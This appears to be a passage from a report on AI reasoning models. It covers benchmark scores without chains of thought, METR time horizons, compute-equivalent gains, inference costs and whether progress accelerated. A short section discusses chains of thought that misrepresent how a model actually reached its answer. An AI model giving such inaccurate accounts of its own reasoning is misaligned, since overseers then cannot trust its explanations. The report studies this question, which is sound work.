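| Test, answered without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
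| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1, short-answer version | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, short-answer version | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, another number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Without a chain of thought, Astra scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the 77.3% that o1 achieved with one. On competition mathematics, including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt raised its score by about 12 more points. But it still did badly on Sudoku and KenKen, where each number restricts the others and a solver usually has to keep track of many consequences.

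Both time horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes, which includes the whole range suggested for Astra. Astra's result also depends on an assumption about tasks it was not given. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so its scores vary too little to show where the curve should fall. The real data alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit.

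To bring the curve down, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave an estimate of 43 minutes. The assumption that Astra would fail such tasks without writing is reasonable, but the number of imaginary tests is arbitrary and changes the result considerably. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using mathematics alone.

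Even if 18.7 minutes is right, Astra cannot dependably do everything that takes a person less time. The reported curve corresponds to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (minutes a person needs ÷ 18.7)^0.554).

| Time a person needs | Astra's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 84% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The horizon also varies widely by task. Among the 16 tests that gave a usable separate estimate, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in an agent's actions. The median was two to three minutes, but this excludes the tests on which Astra did best.

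Memorisation may explain some of the immediate answers. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of older AIME and MATH problems, and that it was no less likely to solve the harder ones. This suggests the model had memorised many of the answers. GPQA has also been public since 2023, so part of Astra's score on it may come from recall. Recall is a less likely explanation for the improvement on newly generated or less familiar tasks.

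### Reasoning as a kind of training

A model trained to reason can now solve problems without writing a long chain of thought. Astra played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly with its reasoning effort set to none, a setting in which it answers at once using the same parameters. If Astra is still a reasoning model in that setting, the term describes how OpenAI trained it and no longer means that it will show any working.

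That would make the term "reasoning model" less useful to someone choosing or testing a model. The line between a chat model and a reasoning model would depend partly on settings, and a score would mean little unless the tester also reported how much the model wrote. A company could also sell a "reasoning model" that gives users and researchers no steps to check.

However, it is unclear whether reasoning training is the reason models have become better at answering immediately. In Greenblatt's tests on randomly generated arithmetic, the reasoning model GPT-5.1 solved 15.7% of problems without a chain of thought, while the chat model GPT-4.1 solved 15.8%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 53.2%. So reasoning training can greatly improve a model's performance with a chain of thought without improving its immediate answers to the same degree. Pretraining, size or other changes may matter more for immediate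 answers.

Astra's results probably do not come from a much deeper network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra may have learned to use a similar number of layers more effectively, or to do more of its computation in parallel.

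### A reliable result or a humanlike process

On a functional view, reasoning is any process that reliably gets from premises to conclusions that follow from them, whether in words, in a network's layers or in an ordinary program. It has to work on a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on planning tasks with meaningless names therefore counts as evidence that it reasons, while the large drop in o1-preview's performance on disguised Blocksworld puzzles is evidence against reasoning in that model. If a chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer, that is a flaw in the model's explanation but not necessarily in its reasoning.

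This view seems to cover too many systems. Planning software solves every small Blocksworld puzzle, and few people would say it thinks. A supporter can accept that the software reasons within a narrow field but require much greater breadth before calling a system "human-level".

A process view requires the system to reach its conclusions roughly as people do, for example by accepting a step because it recognizes that the step follows. The text of a chain of thought is poor evidence of this, because models learn from human writing and their working would probably look human whatever produced it. The maze experiments show that this appearance can mislead, since a person would hardly solve a maze better after writing out the search for a different one.

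But unfaithful chains do not refute the process view's claim either. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people's later explanations may reveal little about how they reached a decision. A person who follows a professor's suggestion might also defend the answer without mentioning the professor. The hint tests had no human comparison group. To settle the question, researchers would need evidence about what happens inside both people and models, and some agreement on which similarities matter.

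The functional view is a better standard for claims about human-level problem solving because researchers can test it without settling how people think. "Thinks before it answers" is fair shorthand for spending more computation on a question, but the evidence doesn't support reading the chain of thought as a record of everything that led to the answer.

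## How large the step was across many benchmarks

Many of the tests described so far suit reasoning models unusually well because a program can check the answers. Large gains on them could reflect improvement in general or only in a few subjects. To find out which, researchers have estimated how much additional training would produce the same gains and have tested whether progress across many benchmarks sped up after reasoning models arrived.

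### The gain measured in pretraining compute

Chat models usually score higher when developers use more compute for pretraining. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain.

To calculate it, they fit an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, then divide it by the compute used for the corresponding chat model. The ratio is about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions.

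A simplified curve shows how this works. If C is compute as a multiple of GPT-4o's, the curve

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.024 + 1.26 × log₁₀ C))

passes through OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4o (50.6%) and o1 (77.3%) at multiples of 1 and 9.

| Pretraining compute, as a multiple of GPT-4o's | Score on this curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 93% |

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the scores. On this curve, raising o1's score by 3 points, about one standard error, would change the gain to about 12, and lowering it by 3 points would change the gain to about 7.

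Ho and Berg think OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, so a ninefold gain would be large relative to the extra compute. Across other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks, their estimates of the gain range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. They think the gain is plausibly larger than the one from the transformer design, at least on these benchmarks.

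Users can switch extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from that of test-time compute. The comparison rests on the assumption that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off gave roughly half the gain, and turning thinking on gave the rest. The two gains multiply, so if the total were a factor of 10, each would be a factor of about 3.2.

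Ho and Berg call several parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had little data, some of it possibly contaminated, and had to guess which chat model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored improvements in pretraining methods. Newer models in a family benefit from these as well as from more compute, so the curve makes compute look more effective than it is and would make the gain from reasoning look too small. The total also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. The estimates are good evidence of a large improvement on some benchmarks, but the figure of 9 is very rough.

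### The part of the gain that users pay for each time

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that most of the gain comes from using more test-time compute. Every answer uses this compute, whereas a developer pays for training once.

Ord used the same Claude models but corrected for output length. Ho and Berg had pointed out that, even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord plotted the new model's scores against the length of its output and compared the old model's score with this trend at the same length. He attributed the difference at equal length to training and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

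| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought had about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's answers, so answers that used them cost about 30 times as much.

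Ord's figures are better evidence about cost than about whether training or longer output mattered more. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long chains productively, so the gain from longer output depended partly on training. His shares are not directly comparable with Ho and Berg's even split, because he divided percentage points and they divided multiples of compute.

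Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

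The price of solving AIME problems fell even faster between o1 and GPT OSS 120B. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in other uses. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it compared prices per token, ignoring how many more tokens reasoning models use.

The reply also disputes Ord's estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the two charts Ord compared from OpenAI's o1 announcement, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. But the charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axes, and later training methods have probably increased the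 gain from reinforcement learning.

Models can cost more to run without becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks also cost more when people do them. If a model spends $1 on a job worth $50 and its successor spends $4 on a job worth $200, both cost 2% of what a person would. Ord accepts this in another essay but worries that costs may grow faster than the tasks. The Redwood essay seems right that a given ability soon becomes cheap, though Ord is right that the newest abilities tend to be expensive at first. The December 2024 results on ARC-AGI, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, were an extreme case.

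### Two ways to track progress

Few benchmarks are useful for long enough to compare models from 2023 with those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. For ARC-AGI, α is 0.21. A model that scores 50% there would be expected to score 78% with 6 more points of capability, and 95% with 14 more.

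METR, by contrast, tracks the 50% time horizon, the measure that *Think Fast* applied to immediate answers. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly software work, and models may use tools and take many steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. At these rates, the horizon is multiplied by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks, and METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period from 2023.

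### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates.

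The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study does not establish an exact rate.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a change.

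### Why the published rates differ

Two other Epoch AI analyses of the ECI give different rates, 15 points a year compared with 8 in one and 14 compared with 6 in the other.

| | 15 against 8 | 14 against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| What separates the two lines | A date, chosen for the best fit | Whether the leading model is a reasoning model |
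| Can the score jump between lines? | No, the lines must meet | Yes |

In one analysis, the slower rate is 8 points a year, partly because the analysis includes the period before GPT-4, when the best score rose about 17 points in 15 months. That is roughly as fast as the later progress with reasoning models, although the early scores are very uncertain. The best score hardly moved for nearly a year after GPT-4, so the rate of 6 points a year used for comparison reflects a slow period.

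The analysis with joined lines puts the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and its 90% confidence interval ends before that release. The requirement that the lines meet could explain the early date, even if reasoning models caused the change. In the other analysis, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 at 137.3 points, about 4.7 above the line for chat models. The two lines cross around February 2024 when extended backwards. A sudden jump in September could therefore look like a gradual speed-up that began months earlier in the joined-line analysis.

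The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the chat models' rate, but on this index it mattered less than the lasting increase in pace. The jump is an average, and the uncertainty ranges around the two lines overlap. GPT-4.5, a chat model OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, slightly above o1-preview but 5 points below o1.

### Several changes at the same time

None of these trends isolates the effect of reasoning training. The April study notes that developers increased test-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within a few months of one another. They also moved their best efforts to reasoning models, so nobody knows how quickly chat models would have improved with the same attention. Epoch AI counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points a year include all later improvements in pretraining, data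 and tools.

Other causes may have contributed later. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research probably explained much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

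The time horizon probably exaggerates the first step to reasoning models. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR originally estimated the horizon at about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 22 for o1-preview and 39 for o1, so most of the increase was within the easier range, below 30 minutes.

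ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

### Where reasoning helped little

Ho and Berg also averaged the scores of reasoning models and their chat counterparts on each benchmark in Epoch AI's collection. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others showed gains of more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative fiction. Similarly, OpenAI's trainers had not preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for some writing tasks.

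One explanation is that reasoning training helps most where developers can use verifiable rewards. This fits the large gains in mathematics and the small ones in fiction, but it does not fit every benchmark. Reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open-ended questions, and WeirdML showed no acceleration even though its scoring is automatic. Large gains seem more likely where answers are easy to check, but they are not guaranteed. The need for vision alone cannot explain the result on GeoBench, because reasoning models also do better on VPCT, another visual test.

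Reasoning probably helps little with a larger share of work than the figure of one tenth suggests. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with definite answers, which suit reasoning models best, so a collection of benchmarks contains too many of them.

### Evidence from work that people have to judge

By late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had extended METR's measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though they kept improving on checkable tasks.

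Results on office work are similar. In a June 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, the systems had to sort through thousands of untidy files and balance conflicting demands. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. In November Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

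These results show that the models are still weak at such work, but they may have improved a lot from even lower scores. On GDPval, a set of office tasks, performance more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to OpenAI's figures in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). This is direct evidence of progress beyond mathematics and programming, though GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its reasoning.

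The Remote Labor Index tests whether models can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, to a standard a client would accept. People compare each result with a professional's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better harnesses contributed to the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and GDPval to bring practical benefits but note that the tasks are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs.
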